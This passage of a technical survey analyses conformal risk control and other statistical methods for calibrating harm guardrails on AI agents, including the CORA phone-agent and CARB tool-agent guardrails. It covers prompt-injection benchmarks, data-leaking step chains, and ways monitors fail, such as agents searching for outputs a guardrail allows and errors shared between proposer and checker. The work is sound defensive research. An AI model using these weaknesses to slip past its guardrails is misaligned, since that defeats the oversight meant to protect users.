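| 0.000001 | 999,999 | 1,999,999 |

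A budget of one in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 labelled cases, and a guardrail with fewer would have to block everything.

A better algorithm can't avoid this when harm is all-or-nothing. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) prove an exact test for any deterministic rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases. Given n + 1 possible cases, the test holds out each one in turn, calibrates the rule on the rest and records the loss on the held-out case. The rule meets the budget for every exchangeable process if and only if these n + 1 losses add up to at most (n + 1) × r for every choice of cases.

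If each loss is 0 or 1, the total is a whole number. When r is below 1/(n + 1), the limit is below 1, so the total must be 0 for every possible set of cases. The rule then cannot miss any conceivable harmful case, regardless of the calibration data. Justifying a less cautious rule would require stronger assumptions, such as the Bayesian guardrail's assumption that the true theory has a positive prior.

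Calibrating on harmful actions alone takes fewer examples, but suitable examples are hard to collect. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then missing one harmful action in 1,000 gives a harm rate of one in a million, and calibrating to that miss rate takes 999 harmful examples. To find that many in ordinary traffic, the developer would have to label about a million actions. Testers could write the examples instead, but those examples may not be exchangeable with the harmful actions that occur in use.

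Dividing the cases into groups also raises the lowest risk budget that the calibration data can support. Luo and Zhou had about 560 calibration images, enough for a budget as low as 0.0018. Five equal groups would have about 112 images each, and the lowest budget for each group would be about 0.009.

### When new patients differ from the old ones

Exchangeability fails if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients. Adhikary and colleagues tested what happens then, using a high-confidence relative of conformal risk control that also relies on exchangeability. They calibrated thresholds for 12 organs on 236 scans from the AMOS collection, with a budget of 10% missed volume per organ. Then they applied the same thresholds to 163 scans from the RAOS collection, which includes cancer patients and people with organs partly or wholly removed.

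Seven of the 12 organs went over budget. The share of the duodenum that was missed rose from 6.3% to 29.7%, and that of the right kidney from 6.4% to 14.3%. The two adrenal glands were among the five organs that stayed within budget, but only because their threshold was 0, which marks the whole scan. Adhikary and colleagues could not determine the cause of the overruns. Losses were nearly the same whether or not patients had had an organ removed, and they had no information about the scanners.

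With only 59 AMOS scans for calibration, typically just two organs went over budget. The smaller set required a wider safety margin, which lowered the thresholds and made the system mark more tissue. The result looked robust because the system was overcautious, and a team that only checked whether the budget held would not have noticed.

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on local cases. With 10 to 15 RAOS scans, conformal risk control brought the average loss for six organs back within the budget, while at least half of the marked volume was correct. But even with 25 scans, the loss exceeded 10% in up to 17.4% of individual scans, depending on the organ, and in the worst cases the system missed nearly the whole organ. The pancreas needed about 20 scans and the oesophagus about 40. For the other four organs, even 100 scans were not enough for useful outlines.

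Another remedy gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the next one. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give each case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and choose the least cautious threshold for which

(weighted sum of the losses + 1) ÷ (W + 1) ≤ r,

where W is the sum of the weights. They prove that

E[loss] ≤ r + Σ wᵢ × dᵢ ÷ (W + 1).

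Here dᵢ measures how much the probabilities of the data change if case i and the next case swap places. It is 0 under exchangeability and can be as high as 1. With 199 equally weighted cases and dᵢ = 0.05 for each, the bound is almost exactly r + 0.05, which is double the budget when r = 0.05. Developers usually don't know dᵢ, so the bound shows how the guarantee weakens but rarely gives them a number to rely on. If attackers invent a completely new method, dᵢ may be near 1, which makes the bound almost uninformative.

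Weighting also raises the floor on the budget to 1/(W + 1). In one experiment, Farinhas and colleagues multiplied the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. W can never exceed 99 with these weights, so the budget cannot go below 1% however many cases the developer collects. A one-in-a-million budget would need weights that shrink by no more than a millionth per step, which would adapt only very slowly.

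If developers know the shift exactly, they can keep the original budget by weighting each calibration loss by how much more or less common that kind of case is in use than in the calibration set. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends this to a calibration set that keeps growing, so that developers can update the threshold as labels arrive, but it takes the weights as given. A hospital may be able to estimate how its scans differ from the calibration scans, but Adhikary and colleagues point out that this may not be enough, because the relation between a scan and its correct outline may have changed too.

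### Losses that can rise with more caution

Step 3 of the proof fails if more caution can increase the loss. Suppose the budget limits the harmful share of released actions, and a guardrail releases 100 actions, two of them harmful. A stricter threshold that blocks 50 of these actions, all harmless, raises the harmful share from 2% to 4%.

Without step 3, the method can pick a bad threshold that looked good by luck. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a case in which every threshold except the safest has a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of the others. If p = 0.2, r = 0.10 and n = 99, a threshold passes if it has at most nine losses, and each unsafe threshold passes with probability about 0.0027. With 100 unsafe thresholds, the expected loss is about 0.047, which is within the budget. With 1,000, at least one will probably pass,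 and the expected loss is about 0.19.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that with m candidate thresholds and n calibration cases, the expected loss exceeds r by at most about √(log(2m) ÷ (2n)), plus a smaller term. For 100 thresholds, the total excess is at most 0.056 with 1,000 cases and 0.018 with 10,000. A developer can subtract this maximum excess from r before calibrating to stay within the original budget. This requires that the cases be independent and come from a fixed distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, and that the safest threshold have an expected loss within the reduced budget.

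Small budgets require a very large number of cases to make the correction small enough. With 100 thresholds, the correction drops below 0.001 only at around 3.2 million cases, and below one in a million at around 3 trillion. Aldirawi and colleagues also give tighter versions for losses that vary little, but they prove that for this selection rule the excess can't in general shrink faster than √(log m ÷ n).

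*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases the correction on how sensitive the threshold is to single cases. Suppose that choosing the threshold without a case raises the loss on that case by at most β on average. If the threshold chosen from all n + 1 cases keeps the expected loss to r − β, then the threshold chosen from n cases meets the budget r. When more caution never raises the loss, β is 0, which gives the original theorem.

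Angelopoulos returned to the polyp images, this time limiting the share of marked pixels that were healthy tissue. With 500 calibration images, the estimated correction was about 0.00007, too small to matter. In a second test, an image classifier answered only when it was confident enough, with a target of at most 10% errors among its answers. This target is similar to a limit on the harmful share of released actions. With 1,000 calibration images, the estimated correction was 0.006, and applying it raised accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above.

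These corrections are far smaller than the general bound of Aldirawi and colleagues would require. But Angelopoulos estimated them by resampling the calibration data and has no proof that such estimates are reliable. The theorem assumes the true correction is known, so a developer who uses an estimate has good evidence that risk stays within the budget, but no guarantee.

### Using the rest of the budget

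The original test adds 1 to cover the worst possible loss on the next case, so the method often leaves part of the budget unused. Bai and Ramdas show how to use the remainder. For each possible next case, their procedure adds up the n + 1 held-out losses and subtracts the total from (n + 1) × r. It divides the difference into n + 1 equal shares, then relaxes the threshold as far as it can without raising the loss on any possible next case by more than that case's share. The total therefore stays within the limit, so the new rule is valid by the exact test. The procedure can be repeated, and the result is no more cautious than the original method on any calibration set.

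The experiment used an image classifier that could answer with one of 100 classes, a group of five classes or "any of the 100", depending on its confidence. With 50 calibration images and a risk limit of r = 0.15, the original method had an average loss of 14.21% and averaged 10.77 classes per answer. After 500 rounds, the loss was 14.95% and the average was 8.92 classes. The answers became more useful because more errors were allowed, so someone who chose r as an outer limit and wanted to keep the unused margin might not want this change.

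With 50 images, the floor is 1/51, or about 0.0196. At r = 0.02, just above the floor, the calibration losses could total at most 0.02. For a version of the classifier that treated all images alike, the original method gave answers containing an average of 99.5 of the 100 classes. An earlier refinement, which replaces the added 1 with the largest loss possible at each threshold, reduced this to 78. This refinement works when cautious settings can only cause small losses, but doesn't help if a single missed harm always produces a loss of 1.

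The equal shares have the same limitation because each share is at most r, while a newly missed harm adds 1 to the loss. A guardrail with all-or-nothing losses and a fixed threshold could therefore never relax the threshold enough to let another harmful case through. Bai and Ramdas offer a different procedure for losses that jump. It adjusts the rule for one possible calibration set at a time, but it requires a finite list of every case that could occur.

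## Held-out error bounds for an image-restoration agent

Conformal risk control meets its budget only on average over calibration sets. To meet a budget with high confidence, a developer can use an upper confidence bound on harm, calculated from held-out calibration data. In *Look Before You Restore*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) calculated such bounds for an AI agent that restores damaged photographs.

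The agent has 33 tools for problems such as rain, haze, noise and blur. Before it runs a tool, a neural network predicts the tool's effect on the image, including the probability of harm. A tool does harm if it leaves the image further from the undamaged original on at least one of three quality measures. On 160 test images, a randomly chosen tool did harm 55.7% of the time, and the network's top choice did harm 42.5% of the time.

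As a diagnostic, Zhang and colleagues looked for a harm threshold C on the predicted probability such that at most 25% of actions below it would be harmful (r = 0.25), with δ = 0.05. They repeated the search in five folds, each with its own network and calibration actions.

| Fold | Calibration actions | Threshold C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 0.4953 |
| 2 | 215 | None qualified |
| 3 | 216 | 0.6596 |
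| 4 | 215 | 0.5929 |
| 5 | 222 | 0.4563 |

An action with a predicted harm probability of 0.55 would pass in folds 3 and 4 but not in folds 1 and 5. In fold 2, a guardrail with this budget would have to block every action.

Part of the scatter is probably sampling noise. If a threshold lets through 100 actions and the true harm rate is 20%, the observed rate will typically be off by about four percentage points, which is most of the five-point gap between the true rate and the 25% limit. The noise may be worse because the 160 images are damaged versions of only 20 photographs, and actions on the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together. The networks also differ between folds, so a score of 0.46 from one may mean the same as 0.66 from another. The five results aren't enough to separate these causes, but they show that a threshold is specific to one network and one set of data. Averaging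 the four thresholds to get 0.55 for a new network would be a mistake, partly because it would ignore the fold in which no threshold qualified.

### Why a predicted 0.2 was not a 20% harm rate

Zhang and colleagues did not correct the network's probabilities to match observed frequencies. They sorted 2,147 actions into ten equal groups by predicted harm. About 30% of the actions in the lowest groups were harmful, more than the network had predicted. Across all ten groups, predicted and observed harm differed by about 11 percentage points on average.

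The training method should have pushed the error in the other direction. It weighted harmful examples 1.4 times as heavily as harmless ones, which should multiply the predicted odds of harm by 1.4. With that distortion alone, a prediction of 0.2 would correspond to a true rate of about 0.15. Other errors evidently had a larger effect at the low end.

A threshold can still work with such scores, because it needs only a useful ranking. If we pick one harmful and one harmless action at random, the network gives the harmful one the higher score about 73% of the time. But the 30% harm rate in the lowest groups is above the 25% limit, so the thresholds in the table would probably have failed on these 2,147 actions. The calibration results come from a different collection of actions, so this doesn't contradict them, but it is a reason for caution about reusing the thresholds elsewhere. No agent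 in the paper used them, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as empirical references, not safety guarantees.

### From harmless cases to an upper bound

The bound that Zhang and colleagues calculated dates from 1934, when the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published it. Suppose a guardrail allows n test actions and k of them turn out to be harmful. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest true harm rate at which k or fewer harms would still occur with probability δ. If there are no harms, the calculation is simple. A harm rate of p produces n harmless actions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to δ gives

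upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With δ = 0.05, n = 299 independent cases without any harm are enough to certify a harm rate just below 1% with 95% confidence. The developer would need 473 cases if one harm occurred and 628 if two did. A budget of one in a million would require about three million cases without harm, three times as many as conformal risk control needs for its weaker guarantee, which holds only on average.

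To keep the upper bound within 25%, a threshold must allow at least 11 actions if none are harmful. If it allows 100 actions, at most 17 can be harmful. Zhang and colleagues required each threshold to cover at least ten actions, but ten actions give a bound of 25.9% even if all are harmless. Their description is unclear about whether the bound or only the observed rate had to meet the 25% target. If 25 of 100 actions were harmful, the observed rate would meet the target, but the upper bound would be about 33%.

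### Testing many thresholds without being fooled by luck

The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a single threshold chosen before the developer looks at the calibration data. Suppose the developer instead tries 20 thresholds, all with true harm rates slightly above the limit. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 64%. Neighbouring thresholds allow mostly the same actions, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

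*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk is above r. The p-value is the probability of seeing the observed number of harms or fewer if the true rate were exactly r. It is at most δ exactly when the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most r. The remaining task is to keep the chance of certifying any threshold whose risk is above r, across all the tests, to at most δ.

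The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing δ equally among the thresholds. Fixed-order testing gives every threshold the full δ, but the developer must decide the order in advance and stop at the first failure. It works because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

This example uses r = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and four thresholds, tested from strictest to loosest. The Bonferroni cut-off is δ ÷ 4 = 0.0125.

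| C | Actions allowed | Harmful | p-value | Fixed order | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 0.037 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.10 | 200 | 4 | 0.026 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.20 | 300 | 10 | 0.112 | Fail, so stop | Fail |
| 0.30 | 400 | 10 | 0.009 | Not tested | Pass |

Fixed-order testing certifies C = 0.10, and Bonferroni certifies C = 0.30. A developer can't run both and keep the better result, because that would again favor lucky results. Fixed-order testing usually certified much more useful settings than Bonferroni in experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

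Neither method assumes that a stricter threshold always lowers the risk, so both can limit the harmful share of allowed actions. If several thresholds pass, the developer can choose among them by any criterion, such as the fewest needless blocks, without further correction.

The Bonferroni correction requires more cases as the number of thresholds grows. To certify a 1% harm rate with no observed harms, a developer needs 299 cases for one threshold, 597 for 20 and 986 for 1,000. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) used 400 calibration prompts to filter false claims out of image descriptions, and corrected for up to 20,000 thresholds. The correction loosened their guaranteed error level from 0.10 to 0.170. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser than the binomial calculation but handles losses between 0 and 1. With 20,000 thresholds, its safety margin alone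 is about 0.12, so they could not have certified an error level of 0.10 even with no errors in the calibration data.

### When language-model outputs cannot pass

A valid test may still certify nothing useful. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many outputs a system must withhold if its usual error rate, μ, is above the limit r. Even if every withheld output is wrong, the errors in the withheld and released outputs together must account for μ. If a is the share withheld, then

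μ ≤ a + (1 − a) × r, and therefore a ≥ (μ − r) ÷ (1 − r).

One large model had an error rate of 0.24 when extracting names from news text. With r = 0.10, it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs. A smaller model with an error rate of 0.42 must withhold at least 35.6%. More calibration data or a better statistical bound can't lower these minimums. Withholding only this much requires a confidence score that separates right from wrong outputs almost perfectly.

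Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, with limits of up to 20%. The three statistical bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 of them. At a limit of 10%, the bounds certified almost no combinations outside one task, extracting data into a fixed format, where the average error was only about 3%.

The same formula applies to the photo agent. If 55.7% of randomly proposed actions are harmful and the limit is 25%, a guardrail must block at least 41% of all proposed actions. The formula matters much less when harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the limit is one in 100,000, a perfect guardrail would need to block only about one action in 1,000. Proving that it works would be harder, since that would take about 300,000 allowed actions with no harm.

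In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) tested threshold selection with few labels. Seven open language models solved school mathematics problems, and each answer was accepted or rejected by a threshold on a signal such as the model's confidence. Each model had only 67 to 158 calibration problems. With 20 thresholds under the Bonferroni correction, r = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, a threshold must accept at least 51 calibration answers to pass, and at 51 none can be wrong. When the error limit was three-quarters of a model's usual error rate, the procedure found a passing threshold in at most 10% of calibration draws for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and signal.

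δ limits the probability that a calibration draw yields a bad threshold. A draw that yields no threshold counts as a success, because the system then accepts nothing. Suppose 100 developers use a procedure with δ = 0.10. If 95 of them get no threshold and the other five get bad ones, the guarantee holds even though every threshold in use is bad. The chance that an issued threshold is bad can be as high as δ divided by the probability of getting one. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure found a threshold in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the limit. The typical excess was small, at 4–12% of the limit in nearly all the settings.

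Developers should therefore report both δ and how often their procedure returns a threshold. They can also raise that rate. Balaji used fixed-order testing but used training data to choose a starting threshold loose enough to accept a sufficient number of cases. This raised the average share of draws that produced a threshold from 10% to 28%.

### Calibrating the plausibility threshold

The same tests could set α, the plausibility threshold of the Bayesian guardrail. Suppose a developer has a log of proposed actions and knows which ones would cause harm. For each action, the log also records every theory's posterior and the probability of harm that theory assigned when the action was proposed. The developer fixes C and replays the log with different values of α.

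Lowering α only adds theories, so the worst-case harm estimate can't fall. The guardrail then allows the same actions or fewer, so harm on the log can't increase.

This steady relationship removes the need for a multiple-testing correction. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that an ordinary upper bound at each setting is enough if risk can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious. The developer starts at the cautious end and relaxes the setting until the bound first exceeds r. The developer can end up with too high a risk only if the bound fails at the point where the true risk crosses r, and the chance of that is at most δ. The most cautious setting must have no risk, and blocking everything meets this requirement.

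Suppose the log has 1,000 proposals, C is 0.05, r is 0.01 and δ is 0.05:

| α | Actions allowed | Harmful actions allowed | Upper bound on harm per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 310 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| 0.01 | 620 | 3 | 0.0077 |
| 0.05 | 840 | 5 | 0.0105 |
| 0.20 | 910 | 9 | 0.0157 |

The developer would choose α = 0.01. This budget limits harm per proposed action. Limiting the harmful share of allowed actions instead would require Learn then Test, because that share can rise as α falls.

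Unlike the theorem-based rule for α, this calibration doesn't require the true theory's prior, and it may permit a much higher α. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over proposals like those in the log, while the theorem covers every action at every step if the true theory is in the set. The calibrated α may regularly exclude the true theory. If the log contains no example of some rare disaster, the test gives no reason to keep the theory that predicts it.

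The proposals must also come from a similar stage of learning. At the start of a slot-machine episode, all 1,024 theories have equal posteriors, but after many pulls a few may have nearly all the probability, so a value of α that works late in an episode could fail badly on the first pull.

### Choosing α and C together

Lowering C also reduces the harm on a fixed log, so a developer could calibrate both thresholds on the same data. But pairs of thresholds, unlike values of a single threshold, can't always be ranked from cautious to permissive. A pair with a low α and a high C and a pair with a higher α and a lower C may each allow some actions that the other blocks.

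Learn then Test can handle this by testing pairs of α and C. Ten values of each give 100 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction over all of them would require 757 harmless cases to certify a 1% limit with δ = 0.05. Another method requires 528 cases. It gives each value of α one-tenth of δ, then tests its ten values of C in order from strict to loose. The developer can then choose the certified pair that blocks the fewest harmless actions.

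Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a similar pair of thresholds for an image classifier. One determined when an image was too unfamiliar to classify, and the other determined how many possible labels to include in an answer. They set limits of 5% on wrongly rejected familiar images and 1% on answers that omitted the correct label, with δ = 0.10. They used 8,000 calibration images to test a grid of about a million pairs, and certified a pair only if it met both limits. Each certified pair's unused share of δ was transferred to its neighbours. The procedure exceeded the limits in about 10% of trials, which matches the rate δ allowed.

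Harm on the log can't fully determine which pair of α and C a guardrail should use. Two pairs may allow the same logged actions but differ on a new danger that only an improbable theory predicts. A guardrail with a lower α is more likely to consider that theory. A designer might therefore set C according to how bad each of the two errors is and calibrate only α, or set a low α to protect against unfamiliar dangers and calibrate only C.

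*LOCUS* (2026) describes another way to correct a probabilistic model with held-out data. The method fits a model of the loss on each case, then uses held-out cases to turn the model's predictions into upper bounds that hold at a chosen rate across cases, even if the model is wrong. A system can flag any case whose bound is too high. This corrects the final loss estimate but does not change the set of plausible theories. Neither Bengio and colleagues, nor *LOCUS*, nor Angelopoulos and colleagues use held-out data to calibrate a harm guardrail's two thresholds together.

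### A guardrail changes its own data

Replaying a log with a lower α can't increase harm, but running a live agent with a lower α can, because blocked actions provide no evidence. Take the folder with three theories again, with C = 0.05. Suppose that before deleting it, the agent proposes to compare its files with the backups, which would reveal whether the folder holds the only copy. But under the "still in use" theory, the comparison has a 6% chance of crashing the program that reads the files.

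At α = 0.20, only "spare copies" counts, so the guardrail allows the comparison. If the comparison shows that the folder holds the only copy, the guardrail blocks the deletion. At α = 0.05, "still in use" also counts, so the guardrail blocks the comparison. The posteriors then don't change, the worst-case estimate for the deletion is still 0.01, and the guardrail allows the deletion. The lower α avoids the small risk of the comparison but leads to a larger harm if the folder holds the only copy.

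The log also differs from actual use when an agent searches for actions the guardrail will allow. Balaji calibrated thresholds on ordinary answers, then had the system generate 32 answers to each problem and keep the one with the highest score. In three of the four combinations of model and signal that returned thresholds often enough to measure, the error rate of accepted answers rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the limit. Calibrating on answers selected the same way restored the guarantee, but the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main cases.

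The photo agent shows a similar effect. After a tool runs, a separate network decides whether to keep the result. It accepted 16 of the 26 harmful results from the agent's own first choices, but only 8 of the 74 from a simpler method of choosing tools. The numbers are small, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the errors of the proposing and checking networks are correlated. The checking network may therefore accept harmful actions that the proposing network also misjudged as safe.

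A certificate also applies only to the system that the developer tested. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies models that grade other models' answers, requires a new calculation whenever the answering model, its sampling settings or the mix of prompts changes. The mix may include attacks, as long as it stays the same. If the judge itself is unchanged, the new calculation takes one pass over a fresh labelled sample.

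Those labels are hard to get if the system receives feedback only on the actions it allows. Kotte proves that under arbitrary changes in the data, no procedure with only this feedback can guarantee a limit on released errors unless it releases nothing. Until it releases something, it has no way to detect whether the outputs are still good or have all become bad. Fixed thresholds exceeded the error limit in 14 of 16 tests when Kotte moved them to new datasets. A monitor that also received the outcomes of withheld outputs stayed within the limit in all 16. The new tasks had error rates of at least 40% and the limit was 10%, so the monitor had to withhold a large share of outputs. On easier data, it released 65–97% of them.

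Researchers can get full feedback in photo restoration by running every tool on a copy and comparing the results with the original. When a guardrail blocks the deletion of a real folder, no one sees what the deletion would have done. The guardrail's developers would need to test the deletion on a copy of the system or ask people to judge the blocked actions, and any errors in those labels would carry over into the calibrated thresholds.

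## Harm limits for agents that act in many steps

When an agent needs many steps to finish a task, its developers have to decide whether the risk budget r limits the share of steps that do harm or the share of whole tasks (episodes) in which any harm occurs. CORA (2026), which guards an agent that operates a phone, applies r to steps, while CARB (2026), which guards agents that call software tools, applies it to episodes. Both use conformal risk control to turn r into a harm threshold C. Neither works with competing theories, so there is no plausibility threshold α to set.

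### CORA: a budget for taps and swipes

A phone agent taps, types and swipes through apps as a person would, so it can also send money or share private photos by mistake. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a model called the Guardian, which scores every proposed action before the phone carries it out. The Guardian is a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text) with a small extra layer that outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. Its input includes the user's goal, the current screen, recent steps and the proposed action, so tapping "Cancel" and tapping "Confirm Transfer" on the same screen can get different scores.

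The Guardian's score is not a probability of harm, though conformal risk control can still use it. About half of the training examples were harmful, and training weighted those three times as heavily as the harmless ones. If nothing else distorted the scores and one real action in 20 were harmful, a score of 0.952 would correspond to a harm probability of about 0.26.

The loss for a step is 1 if the phone executes a harmful action and 0 otherwise. Developers choose C with the same test as for the polyp images, treating each step as one case.

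A blocked action goes to a second model, the Diagnostician, which explains the risk and decides whether to abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reflect. In one example, the user asks the agent to make a "password" document public and editable, and CORA aborts the task. In another, the agent is about to press a one-tap "buy" button, and CORA asks the user to confirm.

Feng and colleagues report results for only one budget, r = 0.05, but they compare the calibrated threshold with fixed ones on the same 1,075 steps. Converting their percentages into counts gives:

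| C | Steps executed | Harmful steps executed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 922 | 6 (0.56%) |
| 0.9 | 957 | 20 (1.86%) |
| 0.952 (calibrated) | 967 | 26 (2.42%) |

The calibrated threshold executes the most actions and stays well within the 5% limit, which Feng and colleagues present as its advantage. But raising C from 0.9 to 0.952 allowed only ten more actions, and six of them were harmful. By the rule for treatment thresholds, the increase is worthwhile only if a harmful action is less than two-thirds as bad as a needless block, which few people would accept if the harmful action were a mistaken bank transfer.

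A budget limits total harm, but meeting it doesn't mean the last few actions were worth releasing. The developer can treat r as an upper limit and choose a stricter C on other grounds. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove that any threshold stricter than the calibrated one keeps the guarantee. They suggest choosing among these thresholds by weighing the remaining harm against the number of interventions.

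The calibrated threshold also depends heavily on the quality of the scores. CORA normally freezes the user's goal at the start and treats text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. When Feng and colleagues switched this protection off, the same 5% budget required C = 0.378, and harm was still higher, at 4.19%.

### What CORA's 5% leaves out

Feng and colleagues write that a user who sets r = 0.01 can expect, on average, that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Their loss doesn't guarantee this, because it averages over all proposed steps, including the blocked ones. The harmful share of executed steps can be as high as

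r ÷ (share of steps executed).

If the guardrail blocks half the steps, up to 2% of the executed ones could be harmful. The harm rates for proposed and executed steps differ little when the guardrail blocks few steps. In the table above, they are 2.42% and 2.7%. But the difference can determine whether a system meets its budget. On the harmful half of Phone-Harm, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues built, CORA's harm rate was below 5% when measured over all steps (4.37%) but above 5% when measured over executed steps (5.34%).

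The budget also doesn't cover what happens to an action after it is blocked. In a separate test of the Diagnostician at the same threshold of 0.952, harm was 5.67% and CORA executed 93.30% of steps. Feng and colleagues don't explain why these figures are higher than before, but it is probably because they include actions that ran after the Diagnostician reviewed them. If both tests used the same 1,075 steps, the review released 36 actions that the Guardian had blocked, and 35 of those were harmful. Replacing the Diagnostician with simple rules raised harm to 8.84%.

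The benchmark comparisons are hard to interpret. The harmful half of Phone-Harm has 150 human-written tasks, split equally among malicious requests, malicious text on the screen and the agent's own mistakes.

| System | Harmful steps executed | "Goal Achievement Rate" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no guardrail | 0.40% | 37.50% |
| AutoGLM, no guardrail | 3.58% | 44.44% |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% |
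| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.47% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% |

Feng and colleagues define the last column as the share of steps executed, not task success as its name suggests. By that definition, an agent with no guardrail should score 100%, so the figures for GPT-5 mini and AutoGLM must reflect something else. CORA executed slightly more harmful steps than AutoGLM did on its own, so these results are poor evidence that the guardrail reduces harm.

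On MobileRisk, an outside benchmark, CORA caught 76% of unsafe cases, compared with 44% for AutoGLM alone, but it also flagged 54% of safe cases, compared with AutoGLM's 26%. Feng and colleagues measured task success on 20 harmless tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark. CORA completed eight, AutoGLM six and GPT-5 mini eleven. They credit the Diagnostician with helping the agent recover from wrong taps. That may be right, but CORA's two-task lead over AutoGLM could easily be chance.

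### CARB: a budget for whole episodes

Some harm results from several steps together, even though each step may look routine on its own. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation, leaking the private field.

CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget) keeps a ledger, a list of harmful events that the developers define in advance, such as private data reaching an outside recipient. The loss for an episode is 1 if any such event happens before the guardrail stops the agent, even if the agent later repairs the damage. This is stricter than Opoku and Banahene's method, which also calibrates on whole runs but gives a loss of 0 to any run that the system rejects, even if a harmful tool call has already happened.

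To set C, Yu and colleagues start from episodes recorded without a guardrail and replay each one at every candidate threshold. The replay goes through the agent's proposals in order, stops before the first one that scores above C, and checks the ledger for the earlier steps. Suppose the fourth proposal leaks data and the scores are 0.14, 0.15, 0.37 and 0.99. The replay stops before the third proposal at C = 0.3 and before the fourth at C = 0.5, so there is no harm in either case. At C = 1, all four run and the loss is 1.

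A proposal's score depends only on the recorded history and the proposal itself, so it is the same at every threshold. Raising the threshold C can therefore extend the permitted part of the episode but never shorten it. Since events are never removed from the ledger, the loss can't fall as C rises, as conformal risk control requires. The resulting guarantee covers the average share of episodes with harm. It requires complete episodes to be exchangeable, but the steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way.

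Yu and colleagues also tested a budget that covers steps instead. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool responses may contain malicious instructions, and recorded 984 episodes for each of two language models. Without a guardrail, harm occurred in 13.3% of episodes with Qwen2.5 and 22.5% with Qwen3. They then calibrated a guardrail to limit harmful steps as a share of executed steps, with budgets of 5% and 10%. The measured rate of harmful steps was always within budget, at 2.7% to 4.4%. But in three of the four combinations of model and budget, harm occurred in as many episodes as without a guardrail. This guardrail was their own simplified version of step-level control, not CORA, and it scored each proposal without its history.

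A developer who has only a per-step harm budget can still derive a limit for episodes. The chance of any harm in an episode is at most the expected number of harmful steps, which is the average number of steps multiplied by the rate of harm per step. To guarantee that no more than 5% of 20-step tasks involve harm, the developer would have to set the per-step budget at 0.0025 or lower.

### What the dependency graph adds

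A guardrail needs some of the agent's history to recognise a leak, but too much history can make harmless actions look dangerous. G-CARB, the graph-based version of CARB, links earlier steps to later ones when they share a file identifier, an account number or an exact piece of text. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the scorer gets only the chain of steps that connects a private source to that proposal. If no such chain exists, the scorer gets the proposal and whatever the proposal depends on. The ledger still covers every executed step.

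The scorer adds fixed weights to a base score of 0.05. Suppose the agent has read a private file and now proposes to upload a file to an outside site. The upload adds 0.25, plus 0.07 because it is a risky kind of action. If the scorer's input includes the earlier private read, that adds 0.10. A connection from the private file to the upload adds another 0.52, while a private read with no such connection adds 0.16.

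| What the scorer sees | Upload of private data | Upload of an unrelated public file |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal alone | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The whole history | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| The linked steps (G-CARB) | 0.99 | 0.37 |

No threshold can separate the two uploads if the guardrail uses only the proposal. Yu and colleagues prove that if 20% of such uploads are leaks and the budget is 5%, this guardrail must stop at least 75% of the harmless ones. Using the whole history separates the two uploads, but a threshold of 0.5 would still block the public one, which G-CARB would allow.

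On AgentDojo with a 5% budget, G-CARB reduced the share of episodes with harm to 3.5% with Qwen2.5 and 4.1% with Qwen3. With Qwen2.5, the share of tasks finished without human help was about ten percentage points higher than when the scorer was given the whole history. However, keeping the same number of earlier steps at random worked just as well. The scorer adds points for private or malicious records even when they are unrelated to the proposal, so removing almost any records lowers the scores and prevents some needless stops.

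Meeting the budget also meant that the agents finished fewer tasks. With the random selection, the share of tasks that Qwen2.5 finished on its own fell from 43.6% without a guardrail to 16.8%. The guardrail stopped 99% of the Qwen3 episodes, and Qwen3 finished almost no tasks.

The evidence for the graph itself comes from episodes that Yu and colleagues constructed. One set had 80 leaks and 240 harmless near-misses, such as a private read followed by an unrelated public upload. Every version of the guardrail stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the near-misses, while the whole-history version stopped a third and the random-selection version stopped two-thirds.

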